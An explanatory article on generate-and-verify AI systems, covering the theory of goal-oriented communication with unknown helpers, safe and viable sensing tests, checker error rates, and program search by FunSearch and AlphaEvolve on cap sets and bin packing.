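# Generate-and-verify AI systems as a way to use a helper one cannot understand

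## What does it mean to use a helper you cannot understand?

A generate-and-verify system draws many candidate answers from an AI model and keeps only those that a separate check accepts. Programmers and mathematicians use such systems to write software, search for mathematical objects and prove theorems. The user doesn't need to trust the model or understand how it reached an answer, as long as the check is sound. Computer scientists studied this situation in the abstract well before language models became useful. In *Universal Semantic Communication I*, Juba and Sudan (2007) asked whether two intelligent beings can communicate meaningfully without any common language or background, and what one could gain from the other. The theory that grew out of their question is called goal-oriented communication.

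### A printer and a supercomputer

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) starts from two everyday cases. In one, a computer has an image to print but lacks the driver that specifies the format of the printer's instructions. In the other, a laptop has a problem it isn't powerful enough to solve. The laptop is connected to a supercomputer that could solve the problem, but has no description of the language the supercomputer accepts. In both cases every bit arrives as sent, but the image isn't printed and the problem isn't solved.

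Claude Shannon's standard mathematical theory of communication is little help here, because Shannon deliberately set meaning aside and asked only how to get data through a noisy channel. Sudan (2009), in *Universal Semantic Communication*, gives the example of a slide presentation that looked fine on an old laptop but comes out garbled on a new one, even though every bit of the file is intact.

Goldreich and colleagues explain meaning in terms of results. They take the idea from philosophers, especially Wittgenstein, who imagined a builder calling "slab!" and an assistant bringing one, so that the meaning of the call is what it gets done. On this view, a computer communicates successfully with a printer when the right page comes out, and there is no further question of whether the two "really" understand each other.

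The model has four parts: a user who has a goal, a helper (a "server" in the theory) whose abilities the user wants, a world, and a referee. The world is everything outside the user's and the helper's own procedures. In the printing case, it supplies the document and receives the printed page. The referee is a rule that classifies what happened in the world as a success or a failure. For printing, it compares the page with the document.

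The referee is a mathematical device for stating the goal in a way that does not depend on anyone's language. The user cannot consult it and may never learn its verdict, so the user needs a test it can carry out itself. Given such a test, Goldreich and colleagues propose a method they call "try and check". The user sends the image in one format, looks at whether the printer responds and what it prints, and moves on to the next format if the result is wrong. They concede that this sounds obvious, and their contribution is to work out the conditions under which it must succeed.

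Checking the result is harder for the laptop than for the computer at the printer, where anyone can compare the printed page with the original. The laptop asked for help because it could not solve the problem itself, so even after it finds the right language by chance and gets an answer, perhaps just "yes", it has no evident way to tell whether the answer is right.

### Unknown languages and unexplained answers

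Calling a helper unintelligible can mean either that the user does not know its language or that the user can read its output but cannot see why it is correct.

In principle, a translator can remove the barrier of an unknown language, though finding one may be slow. Suppose a procedure U would achieve the goal if the helper spoke U's language, and let f translate from U's language into the helper's. The user can then apply f to every message U sends and the reverse translation, f⁻¹, to every message that comes back. Goldreich and colleagues treat f as a good translator exactly when this combination achieves the goal.

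Translation doesn't help when an answer is already in a language the user reads but comes without an explanation. The clearest examples are in mathematics, where a proof can be valid without showing why the theorem is true, as the Live Science opinion article *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* points out. The proof it discusses first appeared as some 17 million lines of code. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, says people may fail to understand a proof either because the author explained it badly or because it is too complex for anyone to read in a lifetime, according to Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*. A bad explanation can be improved. In October 2026 OpenAI published a 49-page AI proof of a weaker statement related to the Riemann hypothesis, and within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University reported condensing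 the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Whether every proof can be condensed in this way is an open question.

Language models mostly raise the problem of the unexplained answer. People write to them in English and get back English, Python, or a formal proof language with a public manual. A little of the printer problem remains in prompting, which is more a nuisance than a barrier. Two wordings of the same request can produce answers of different quality, and users often find the better one only by trying both. The serious difficulty is that a page of fluent reasoning, or three hundred lines of tidy code, may or may not be right.

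A language model's failures are harder to notice than a printer's. A printer that receives the wrong format usually produces gibberish or nothing, so the failure is obvious. A language model's wrong answers tend to look much like its right ones, so users can learn very little from a glance at the output and have to rely almost entirely on their test.

In another respect it is easier. Goldreich and colleagues call a goal "intellectual" when the referee's verdict depends only on what the user and the world communicate to each other. A sufficiently powerful user could reach such a goal alone. Factoring a number and proving a theorem are intellectual goals, but printing is not, because computing power alone cannot put ink on paper. When the goal is intellectual, the helper's output is only a candidate, and the user can examine it and discard it before it affects anything, whereas a bad print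 job has already used up the paper.

### The basic loop

Generate-and-verify systems exploit this freedom to discard. They differ a good deal in their details, but most follow the same steps:

1. The user writes a specification, a formal stand-in for what they want. It may be a mathematical statement, a set of tests or a formula for a score.
2. The system asks a generator, usually a language model, for many candidates. The sampling is partly random, so the same request yields different answers.
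3. A checker, a procedure separate from the generator, examines each candidate against the specification.
4. The system keeps the candidates that pass, or the ones that score best, and discards the rest.
5. In some systems, information from the check goes into the next request. This may be an error message, or the best candidates so far with an instruction to improve on them.

The simplest version, called best-of-N sampling, leaves out the last step. The model generates N answers, and the checker picks the one with the highest score. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, a 2025 paper on checkers that guide a model while it writes, notes that even this can bring non-trivial gains.

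Omar Fawzi, a computer scientist who worked with Google DeepMind on the program-search system FunSearch, says in his slides *FunSearch* (2026) that the team does not trust the language model's answers when it is asked directly. They trust the verification, which also has to be fast. The model supplies programs that are at least meaningful, so that the search is not overwhelmed by random text.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses q for a question and r for one of K sampled responses. A label y(q, r) is 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise, while v(q, r) is the score a verifier gives it. The weak point is that the user wants a response with y = 1 but can compute only v. In the older theory's terms, y corresponds to the referee's verdict and v to the user's own test. The verifiers in that paper are learned models, so v is a rough guide to y. The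 systems that inspire the most confidence use an ordinary program for v, and people can inspect every step of it.

### Why checking can cost less than finding

This helps only if checking an answer is easier than producing it. For many problems it is far easier, as a factorisation from 1903 shows.

The number 2⁶⁷ − 1 is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Édouard Lucas's calculations in the nineteenth century had indicated that it was not prime, but Lucas's method did not yield the factors. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, describes the search for them. Cole first used known facts about the remainders of squares to rule out most possible divisors, sifted the first sixteen million natural numbers, and found nothing. Cole then looked for a way to write the number as a difference of two squares, x² − y², since this splits at once into (x − y)(x + y). After several more rounds of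 sifting one candidate for x remained, 381,015,982,504, and it gave

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Checking this takes one long multiplication, nine digits by twelve, which means 108 small products and some addition. Corry's *Hunting Prime Numbers* explains that two legends about Cole rest on a single unreliable source, the mathematician Eric Temple Bell. In one, Cole did the multiplication on a blackboard before the American Mathematical Society without saying a word. In the other, he later said the search had taken "three years of Sundays". The difference in effort between the search and the check doesn't depend on either story.

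The person who does the multiplication does not need to know anything about remainders of squares. It also does not matter whether Cole was careful, lucky or a fraud, because the check depends only on whether the product is correct. The user of a generate-and-verify system hopes to be in the same position.

Computers can now factor much larger numbers, but finding the factors is still far harder than checking them. In September 2026 Eric Lu of Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from an old public challenge. The work took about 4,900 GPU-days (days of running one graphics processor), which Lu priced at roughly $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). A laptop can multiply the two factors back together in far less than a second.

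Sudoku is similar. A checker only has to look for repeats in the rows, columns and boxes. On larger grids this takes modestly longer, as SciLogs' *On Trial* explains, while the known ways of solving the puzzle become very slow. NP is computer scientists' name for the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Sudoku on grids of any size is among the hardest of them, because a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the rest. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, and Scientific American's *The Math Mystery That Connects Sudoku, Flight Schedules and Protein Folding* notes that doing either would win a million-dollar prize. The gap between finding and checking is therefore very well supported but unproven.

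How easily a user can check an answer also depends on how they put the question. They can check that a round trip by air stays within a budget by adding up the fares. Checking that no cheaper trip exists would mean ruling out all the others, and nobody knows a quick way to do that in general. Users who ask for "the best" often don't notice that they have made the answer much harder to check.

### Checkers and their mistakes

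Multiplication is an exact check, one that settles whether a candidate meets the specification. The most powerful exact checkers are proof assistants, programs such as Lean in which people or models write mathematical statements and proofs as code. A small core of the program, the kernel, then checks every logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that using one program to check another's output is not circular here, because a language model is statistical and loose while a kernel applies fixed rules literally, so the two are unlikely to both be wrong at once.

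Most software has no exact check available, so programmers run the candidate program on a finite number of chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers and no test list contains duplicates. A program that sorts correctly but deletes duplicates will pass every test. The same limit applies outside programming. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a way of doing economic theory with an AI agent assigned to attack each claim, observes that a surviving claim has only survived the attacks that were tried, and that an error shared by the proposer and the attacker would go undetected.

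Some tasks have no right answer, only better and worse ones, so the checker returns a numerical score. FunSearch, for instance, scores a program by the size of the mathematical set it builds. Unlike a yes-or-no check, a score shows which of a thousand failed attempts came closest, so the system can keep the best few and build on them. But somebody has to choose what to measure, and a high score means little if they choose badly.

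A checker can make two kinds of error: accepting a wrong candidate (a false accept) and rejecting a right one (a false reject). Even an exact check can produce false accepts if the specification leaves out something the user wants. Cole wanted prime factors, but multiplying the factors does not test whether they are prime. For example, 3 × 4 = 12 passes the same check, although 4 is not prime.

How much a given rate of false accepts matters depends on how often the generator is right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) expresses the chance that an accepted answer is wrong as (1 − α)ε/ρ, where α is the share of the model's attempts that are right, ε is the share of wrong attempts that the checker passes, and ρ is the share of all attempts that pass. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. If half of the attempts are right, about 2% of the accepted answers are wrong.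 If only one attempt in a hundred is right, about 66% are wrong with the same checker. The paper found this pattern when human experts re-marked answers that had passed an imperfect checker. A larger share of the accepted answers were wrong on problems where the model had needed more attempts to get anything through. A small error rate in the checker therefore does the most damage on hard problems, where it is also most tempting to draw many samples.

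False rejects usually do less harm, because the system can draw another sample, but they become serious when they are systematic. If the checker accepts "0.5" but rejects "1/2", a model that always writes fractions will fail however many samples the system draws.

The two errors can also have unexpected effects when the budget for attempts is limited. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) simulates faulty checkers on 1,319 school mathematics problems. For a method that keeps trying each problem until an answer passes, a few false accepts increased the number of problems solved correctly at moderate budgets, because the method moved on from hard problems that would otherwise have used more attempts. But some of the answers the user receives are then wrong, and the checker cannot identify them.

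## When is trial and error guaranteed to work?

In *Communication Amid Uncertainty*, Sudan explains when people can manage without a common language. In one example, a traveller asks a resident for directions, and the resident answers in a language the traveller doesn't know. The traveller can use trial and error here too, by guessing what the words mean, walking accordingly, and guessing again if the walk ends in the wrong place. This only works if the traveller can recognise the destination. The traveller doesn't have to learn the whole language, because most of its words never come up in directions.

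Goldreich and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem with explicit conditions. Most of them concern the traveller's ability to recognise success, and some are less obvious than the story suggests.

### What a goal is

The user, the helper and the world act in rounds, and each follows a strategy. A strategy is a rule that determines a party's next state and the messages it sends, based on its current state and the messages it has just received. The rule may involve randomness.

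A goal consists of a set of world strategies and a referee. The set covers everything the world might do, such as every document someone might want to print. The referee is a function R that takes the whole history of the world's states (infinite in the basic theory) and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. A user and a helper achieve the goal if R returns 1 with probability 1, whichever strategy in the set the world follows.

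R depends only on the world's states because Sudan rules out the alternatives. The user and the helper may both change their behaviour along the way, and a transcript of their messages means different things in different languages.

Some goals cannot be achieved in any language. If the world tosses a coin in every round and the user must name the result without any information about it, no helper makes a difference. But if the world shows the coin to the helper and the referee accepts an answer two rounds late, a suitable helper can pass the result on, and the user always succeeds. The theory covers only goals that could be achieved with a shared language, and concerns whether they can still be achieved when the language is unknown.

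The main theorem covers what Goldreich and colleagues call compact goals. In a compact goal, a second function R′ assigns each state of the world a provisional verdict: 1 if things look fine, 0 for a failure, and ⊥ if it is too early to tell. The run succeeds if R′ returns 0 only finitely many times and never stays at ⊥ forever. For example, a user with an endless series of print jobs gets a verdict after each job and succeeds if all but finitely many come out right. This definition is forgiving, since a user who spoils the first billion jobs and prints perfectly from then on has still achieved the goal.

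### Helpful helpers and universal users

A helper counts as helpful if at least one user strategy achieves the goal with it from any starting state. Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, explain why the starting state matters. They imagine a helper that can answer every yes-or-no question but holds a secret random bit for each round and reverses its answer whenever that bit is 1. A user who knew the bits could recover every correct answer, but the replies would be useless to anyone else. The definition rules this helper out because it requires a single strategy to succeed after any earlier exchange.

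The same requirement rules out a printer that locks up for good after three bad jobs, because no strategy can succeed once it has locked. The theory therefore assumes that a wrong attempt does no permanent harm.

The definition does not require the helper to speak the user's language. *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* notes that a helper can choose any language and still count as helpful, because it only has to help some user who speaks that language.

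A universal user for a class of helpers is a single strategy that achieves the goal with every helper in the class, again from any starting state. Such a strategy can exist only if every helper in the class is helpful. That condition isn't sufficient, as a class of just two printers shows.

### Two printers

In each round the world gives the user a bit, 0 or 1, and the referee requires the same bit to be on paper two rounds later. One printer prints whatever bit it receives, and the other prints the opposite. A user who knows which printer it has can send the bit unchanged to the first or flipped to the second. But the user gets no feedback, from the printer or the world, about what was printed.

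No strategy works with both printers. Whatever bit the user sends, exactly one of the two would print it wrongly. The user receives the same information in either case, so its messages can't depend on which printer is attached. The errors it would make with the first printer and those it would make with the second therefore add up to one per round, so over an endless run at least one of the two counts is infinite. Random choices don't help, because the same count applies to any fixed sequence of coin tosses. More computing power doesn't help either, because the difficulty doesn't come from the size of the search, which covers only two languages.

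Goldreich and colleagues then add feedback. With each new bit to print, the world sends a second bit that indicates whether the last printed bit was right. The user now starts by sending bits unchanged, and switches permanently to flipping them if the first report shows an error. This strategy achieves the goal with both printers, though a few bits at the start may be printed wrong.

### Safe and viable sensing

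The extra bit serves as a sensing function, which is the theory's name for the user's own test. In every round it returns 1 if all seems well and 0 as an alarm. Each user strategy comes with its own sensing function, because what counts as a good sign depends on what the user is doing. The basic definitions are these:

- A sensing function is safe, for a given user strategy and helper, if a run that fails the goal contains infinitely many alarms, with probability 1.
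- It is viable, for a given user strategy and helper, if a run contains only finitely many alarms, with probability 1.

Safety and viability must both hold from every starting state. If a sensing function has both properties for some user and helper, that pair achieves the goal, because viability allows only finitely many alarms and safety means that a failing run would have infinitely many.

Neither safety nor viability is useful alone. A function that returns 0 in every round is safe, because every failing run contains infinitely many alarms, but so does every successful run, as with a smoke detector that never stops ringing. A function that returns 1 in every round is viable but misses every failure, like a smoke detector with no battery. Juba's *Compatibility among Diversity* makes the same point about sensors that are always negative or always positive.

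Safety roughly corresponds to avoiding a checker's false accepts, and viability to avoiding its false rejects. Safety has to hold more widely, because a user who doesn't know which helper they have will run many strategies that weren't meant for it. Safety must hold in all of these mismatched pairings, while viability is needed only when a strategy is paired with a helper it suits.

A viable test may even miss some successes. In Juba's example, a user controls a warehouse robot remotely, and the robot may put a package in the right place where no sensor has a clear view of it. Juba accepts that the test misses this success as long as the user can take a further step that makes it visible, such as moving whatever blocks the view or having another robot signal that the package has arrived. A test that reported a delivery when the package was elsewhere would be unacceptable.

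### The existence theorem

The main theorem uses a stricter kind of viability, with a deadline. A sensing function is strongly viable if there is a known number of rounds, which may grow with the size of the task, after which it raises no more alarms. This has to hold with probability at least 2/3. The theorem then makes four assumptions:

1. The goal is compact.
2. A program can list the candidate user strategies one after another, U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, together with the sensing function and the deadline that belong to each.
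3. For every helper in the class, the list contains at least one strategy whose sensing function is strongly viable with that helper.
4. The sensing functions are safe with every helper in the class.

Under these assumptions there is a universal user for the class.

In the proof's construction, the user starts with strategy U₁ and follows it, ignoring any alarms until its deadline passes. After this grace period, the first alarm makes the user switch to U₂, which gets its own grace period, and so on down the list. Each strategy needs a grace period because the previous one may have left problems behind. For example, a printer may still have half of a garbled job in its memory, which would make even the right strategy look bad for a while.

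Assume for the moment that strong viability holds with certainty. Once the user reaches a strategy that suits the helper, the user never drops it, because no alarm comes after the grace period. Now suppose the run fails. If the user kept some strategy for good, safety would guarantee infinitely many alarms, at least one of them after the grace period, and the user would drop that strategy. So in a failing run the user drops every strategy on the list. But the list contains a strategy that suits the helper, which the user would never drop, so the run can't fail.

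The user may well settle on a strategy before it reaches the one whose existence the assumptions guarantee. If no alarm ever makes it switch, safety guarantees that the goal is being achieved, and the user has no reason to look further. It never finds out which helper it has been dealing with, or whether it has learned the helper's language in any fuller sense.

The goal's compactness matters here because each discarded strategy may have caused failures. The user discards finitely many strategies and spends finitely many rounds on each, so they cause only finitely many failures, which the referee allows.

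When viability holds only with probability 2/3, a false alarm can make the user drop the right strategy. The user can recover by going through the list in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, which repeats every strategy infinitely often. Each time the user tries the right one, the probability of dropping it is at most 1/3. The chance of dropping it ten times in a row is at most 1 in 59,049, and with probability 1 the user eventually settles on a strategy.

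The theorem doesn't assume that the user knows anything about the helper's language or that the helper is more powerful than the user. A printer, for example, can be far weaker than the computer that uses it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the user will succeed quickly. Goldreich and colleagues advise against building this user, and they prove that a long search is unavoidable for some classes of helpers, such as a class in which each helper requires a different password.

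In practice, the fourth assumption causes most of the difficulty. It requires nothing beyond helpfulness if the world reports the referee's provisional verdict to the user in every round, because that report is a sensing function that is safe with every helper. A universal user then exists for any class of helpers that strategies on the list can use. The same is true if the user can see the entire state of the world and work out the verdict from it. The assumption is hard to meet only when the outcome is partly hidden from the user, or when judging it takes more computation than the user has.

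### Endless runs and single attempts

The theorem shows that safe and viable sensing is sufficient for trial and error to work. Whether it is also necessary depends on whether the user has an endless series of tasks or just one.

With an endless series, a universal user always has a sensing function, but the function can be trivial. For example, a user who is universal for some class of helpers can use a test that always returns 1. The test is viable, as before. It is also safe with every helper in the class, because the user never fails with any of them and the test therefore has no failures to miss. The user can succeed without this test, since it carries no information.

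Goldreich and colleagues also describe goals that a universal user can reach with no feedback at all. In one family of goals, the world gives the user a message x at the start of each session, and the session succeeds if the world receives a particular response, f(x), from the helper before the session ends, whatever else the helper sends. In session number i, the user tries the first i strategies on its list in turn, then ends the session. If the seventh strategy works in every session, then every session from the seventh onwards contains the right response, though the user never learns which strategy produced it. Similarly, someone who needs one good copy from a printer and doesn't mind spoiled sheets could send the document in every known format. This wouldn't work for the two printers, where a single wrong bit counts as a failure.

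A one-shot goal is a single task, such as printing one boarding pass, with no later rounds to make up for an early mistake. The user has to decide when to stop, and the referee judges the state of the world at that moment. The definition allows only a negligible probability of failure.

If a user is universal for a class of helpers, then the goal has almost certainly been achieved whenever the user stops while working with one of them. Whether the user has stopped is therefore a safe sensing function for that class, even if nobody designed it as a test. Juba states that, for a finite goal and a given set of helpers, a user strategy that works with all of them exists if and only if there is a sensing function that is safe for the set and viable with every helper in it. Juba and Sudan (2008), in *Universal Semantic Communication II*, had earlier stated the result in terms of verification, with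 a user able to achieve a goal universally if and only if there is a related goal that the user can verify and that is sufficient for the original one.

A person who needs one right answer from an unknown helper can't replace a safe test with a cleverer search, because any search that reliably stopped at the right moment would already contain such a test.

The equivalence fails for endless runs, as the forgiving printer tray shows, but good sensing can still limit the number of failures. The basic theorem guarantees only that this number is finite. If the sensing functions also detect failures within a known time, a refined version of the theorem bounds it.

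### Why the test must withstand a hostile helper

Safety is always relative to a particular class of helpers. If every helper in the class is helpful, the user might save effort with a test that well-meaning helpers would pass and only a deceiver could fool. This works with a single known helper. For example, a user who knows the printer's format and trusts the printer can send the page without checking the result.

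Goldreich and colleagues prove that this shortcut is unavailable once the class of helpers is rich enough. The class has to include helpers that understand the user's messages only when extra bits are added to the front. A test is strongly safe, with bound B and error ε, if, whenever something goes wrong, there is a probability of at least 1 − ε that either the test raises an alarm within B rounds or the whole run contains at most B errors. Suppose a user achieves the goal with at least one helper, and the user's test is strongly safe with every helper that can serve some version of the user that adds such bits. Then the test is strongly safe with every helper, with an error of at most 2ε.

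The proof starts from the opposite assumption and builds a helper that contradicts it:

1. Suppose some hostile helper fools the test with probability greater than 2ε. Because strong safety comes with bounds, the failure shows up within some finite number of rounds.
2. In that many rounds the user sends only messages up to some length, say i bits, apart from a small share of cases that the gap between 2ε and ε can absorb.
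3. Now combine two helpers in one. When a message has at most i bits, the combined helper behaves like the hostile one. When a message is longer, it strips off the first i + 1 bits and passes the rest to a good helper, the one with which the user can achieve the goal.
4. The combined helper is helpful, since a user who puts i + 1 extra bits in front of every message gets all the assistance of the good helper.
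5. The original user adds no extra bits, so it meets the hostile behaviour, and the test fails with probability at least ε. The test was therefore not strongly safe with all the helpful helpers.

The combined helper need not have bad intentions. It serves one group of users well, and its messages happen to mislead everyone else. A user who knows nothing about a helper's language can't rule out that ordinary replies in that language will look like success when they aren't. Sudan contrasts this theory with cryptography, where the user understands the other party but doesn't trust it. Here the user may have every reason to trust the helper but doesn't understand it. By this theorem, both users need equally strong tests.

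Juba reports a practical consequence from work on network software that repairs its own incompatibilities. Although the designers were aiming for compatibility, they needed exactly the protections against attackers that engineers had originally put into IPsec, an optional security extension of the internet protocol.

The time bound in strong safety is essential. The test that always returns 1 is safe in the weaker sense for a universal user and all the helpers it can work with, but it is useless with a helper that never sends anything. The richness of the class matters just as much, because a user with solid grounds for excluding most of the strange helpers can use a weaker test, though the guarantee is then only as reliable as those grounds.

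### Which problems an unknown helper can solve

The theory began with a result about the laptop that gets an answer from a supercomputer. Juba and Sudan considered a user who can toss coins and whose computing time grows at most polynomially with the length of the question. The user wants a yes-or-no answer from a helper that may have unlimited computing power. If they shared a language and the user trusted the helper completely, the helper could settle any such question, including ones that no computer program can decide. Juba and Sudan asked how much of this is still possible when the user doesn't know the helper's language.

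Their answer is the class PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the length of the input, however long the computation takes. Every problem in NP belongs to PSPACE, because a computer can try the candidate solutions one at a time and reuse the same memory. PSPACE also contains problems for which nobody knows a short, checkable solution, such as deciding which player can force a win from a given position in the game Hex, on boards of any size. A complete winning strategy has to cover every possible reply, so writing it out would take an enormous amount of space.

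Juba and Sudan construct a universal user for the hardest problems in PSPACE, which are called PSPACE-complete because every other problem in the class reduces to them quickly. The user tests answers with an interactive proof, in which randomised questions almost always expose a false claim, whatever the other side replies. Earlier research had shown that such proofs exist for exactly the problems in PSPACE. Because the user doesn't know how to put its questions to the helper, it guesses a way of interpreting the helper, a time limit, and the answer itself, yes or no. It then uses that interpretation to run the interactive proof for that answer. The proof fails if the interpretation is wrong, because the replies are then useless, and it also fails if the answer is wrong. The user tries new guesses until a proof succeeds.

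This test is safe because the proof protects the user whatever the helper replies. Viability is harder to show, because the helper may only answer yes-or-no questions about Hex positions, not supply proofs. But working out an honest prover's reply at each step is itself a problem in PSPACE, so the user can convert it into another question of the kind the helper already answers. In parallel, the user runs a slow exhaustive computation that needs no help, so the user eventually stops even if the helper is useless.

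Outside PSPACE the guarantee breaks down. Juba and Sudan take any class of helpful helpers that is closed under translation, which means that if a helper belongs to the class, so does the same helper speaking through any efficient, reversible dictionary. They show that for a problem outside PSPACE, every user fails with some helper in the class. The argument splits into two cases:

- Suppose first that no helper of any kind can mislead the user. Then the user must also be right when it faces a helper whose replies are chosen to end the conversation as quickly as possible. A computer with polynomial memory can work out those replies by trying all the possibilities, and can simulate the whole conversation. It thereby solves the problem without any helper, so the problem was in PSPACE after all.
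- Suppose instead that some helper can mislead the user. Joining it to a good helper by message length, as in the proof about hostile helpers, gives a helper in the class that is helpful to somebody and misleads this user.

The limit comes entirely from misunderstanding, since it holds even if the helper is all-powerful and perfectly willing. Juba and Sudan mention virus detection as a task where it might matter, because the general problem may be impossible for any program to decide. Sudan cautions that the argument for this negative result forces only finitely many mistakes, so it doesn't rule out a user who gets a few questions wrong and all the others right.

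The positive result benefits the user only if PSPACE contains problems that the user couldn't have solved alone in the time available. Juba and Sudan had to leave open whether it does, and they concede that if it doesn't, the conversation may only appear to benefit the user.

Sudan lists a more practical objection when he asks who wants to talk to a PSPACE-complete helper. No real machine solves all PSPACE problems at any useful size. The general theory of Goldreich and colleagues avoids the objection by making no reference to the helper's power. Juba and Sudan had already moved in that direction with a second, less famous result about a helper that succeeds only some of the time.

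In that setting, each yes answer has a witness, a short piece of evidence that the user can check alone, such as the factors of a number. The user translates problems into the helper's language with a function f, and translates the replies back into witnesses with a function g. The helper counts as helpful if, for some efficient f and g, this produces a valid witness for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of the problems of size n, where p is a polynomial. A helper that succeeds once in a thousand attempts can qualify, so this part of the early theory is the closest to drawing many samples from a language model.

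Juba and Sudan prove that a universal user exists here too. It tries pairs of translations one after another on a stream of problems, and keeps a pair as long as enough of the witnesses pass. After a certain number of problems, it has valid witnesses for at least a fraction 1/P(n) of them, where P is another polynomial that depends on the helper. The user needs very little memory, because between problems it stores only its place in the list of pairs, the number of trials so far and the number of successes.

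## How does program search get discoveries from unreliable guesses?

Program search is a form of generate-and-verify in which the best attempts so far go into the next request. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, works this way. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues reported that it had beaten the best known answers to several open problems. Their main example was the cap set problem.

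### The cap set problem

A point in dimension n is a list of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. Adding points means adding them position by position and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 3. Three different points lie on a line exactly when they add up to all zeros. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, and the problem is to find the largest one in each dimension.

Dimension 2 has nine points, which fit on a three-by-three grid. The rows, columns and diagonals are lines, including diagonals that leave the grid on one side and re-enter on the other. For example, (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0) add up to (3,3), which counts as (0,0). The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set because their four possible triples add up to (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2), none of which is (0,0).

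Five points are too many. Each row can hold at most two, so the rows must hold two, two and one. The point alone in its row lies on three other lines, which together cover the other two rows. The remaining four points lie on these three lines, so at least one of the lines contains two of them as well as the lone point.

The largest cap sets in dimensions 3 to 6 have 9, 20, 45 and 112 points. Nobody knows the maximum in any higher dimension. Dimension 8 has only 6,561 points, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the number of possibilities to search at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰. Checking a proposed answer is easy, because two points determine the third point on their line. For a set of 512 points, a checker goes through all 130,816 pairs and confirms that the third point on each pair's line is not in the set.

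### How FunSearch works

The user supplies a program with one part left open. For cap sets, the program gives every point a priority, goes through the points from highest to lowest priority, and keeps each point that doesn't complete a line with two points already kept. The language model rewrites only the function that computes the priority. A separate evaluation function, which the model can't change, checks that the result is a cap set and returns its size.

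The first version of the priority function returns 0 for every point, so the skeleton takes the points in numerical order. In dimension 2 it keeps (0,0) and (0,1), skips (0,2), keeps (1,0) and (1,1), and rejects the rest, which gives the four-point set above. In general it keeps exactly the points that contain no 2. That makes 8 points in dimension 3, one short of the maximum, and 256 in dimension 8. The search then goes through the same steps over and over:

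1. The system picks two priority functions from its database, with a preference for high scores.
2. It writes them into a prompt as version 0 and version 1, with the better one second, and adds the opening line of an empty version 2.
3. The language model fills in version 2. The team used Codey, a general model for writing code, and did not train it further on their problems.
4. An evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function. It discards the function if the program crashes, exceeds its time limit (30 seconds for cap sets) or produces an invalid set.
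5. The database stores the function with its score.

The prompt shows a series of improving versions, with no instruction to do better. A model trained on code tends to continue such a pattern. Most continuations are useless, and the evaluator filters them out.

The search can get stuck when all the stored programs are variations on one mediocre idea. FunSearch therefore divides its database into ten separate populations, called islands. Both programs in a prompt come from the same island, and the system stores the new program there. Every four hours, it empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

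Within an island, the system groups programs that get identical scores on every input. It picks a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score, and then favours shorter programs in that group. T starts at 0.1 and falls, so a group that scores one point higher is at least 22,000 times as likely to be picked. Selection within an island therefore almost always picks the best group, so much of the variety has to come from keeping the islands separate.

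### What FunSearch found

In dimensions 3 to 7, FunSearch matched the best known sizes. In dimension 8, it found a cap set of 512 points, where the record had been 496. A simple way to build large cap sets is to combine every point of one cap set with every point of another. Combining the 112-point set in dimension 6 with the 4-point set in dimension 2 gives 448 points in dimension 8. Mathematicians had reached 496 with more elaborate combinations, but FunSearch's skeleton contained no method for combining smaller sets.

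The paper's results took on the order of a million samples from the model. Only 4 of 140 runs in dimension 8 reached 512, but the other 136 don't weaken the result, just as Cole's dead ends didn't weaken the factorisation.

FunSearch also worked on online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and a program must put each into a bin before the next arrives, using as few bins as possible. Two standard rules are first fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which uses the fullest bin that still has room. The model rewrote the function that ranks the bins. The table gives the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum for someone who knows all the items in advance.

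| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 (smallest public benchmark) | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR4 (largest public benchmark) | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull distribution, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull distribution, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

For the public benchmarks, the search used only problems of the smallest size, so the gains on OR4 show that the rule also works on larger ones. According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, all ten repeated runs on Weibull data beat both standard rules. Several of the discovered programs put an item in the tightest bin only if it leaves almost no gap. Otherwise, they choose a bin with more space left over, which avoids small gaps that no later item will fill.

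This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the cap set. The evaluator confirmed that the 512 points contain no line, whereas a packing score is an average over sample problems. A high score gives good reason to expect similar results on similar data, but it doesn't guarantee them for a warehouse whose items follow a different pattern.

### From one function to whole programs

In May 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). It can rewrite an entire file of several hundred lines in any programming language, whereas FunSearch rewrote one Python function of 10 to 20 lines. It also uses stronger models, with Gemini 2.0 Flash making many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro making occasional better ones. The prompt can include a description of the problem, relevant papers and the results of earlier runs. With this extra help the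 system needs thousands of samples instead of millions, so each evaluation can take hours.

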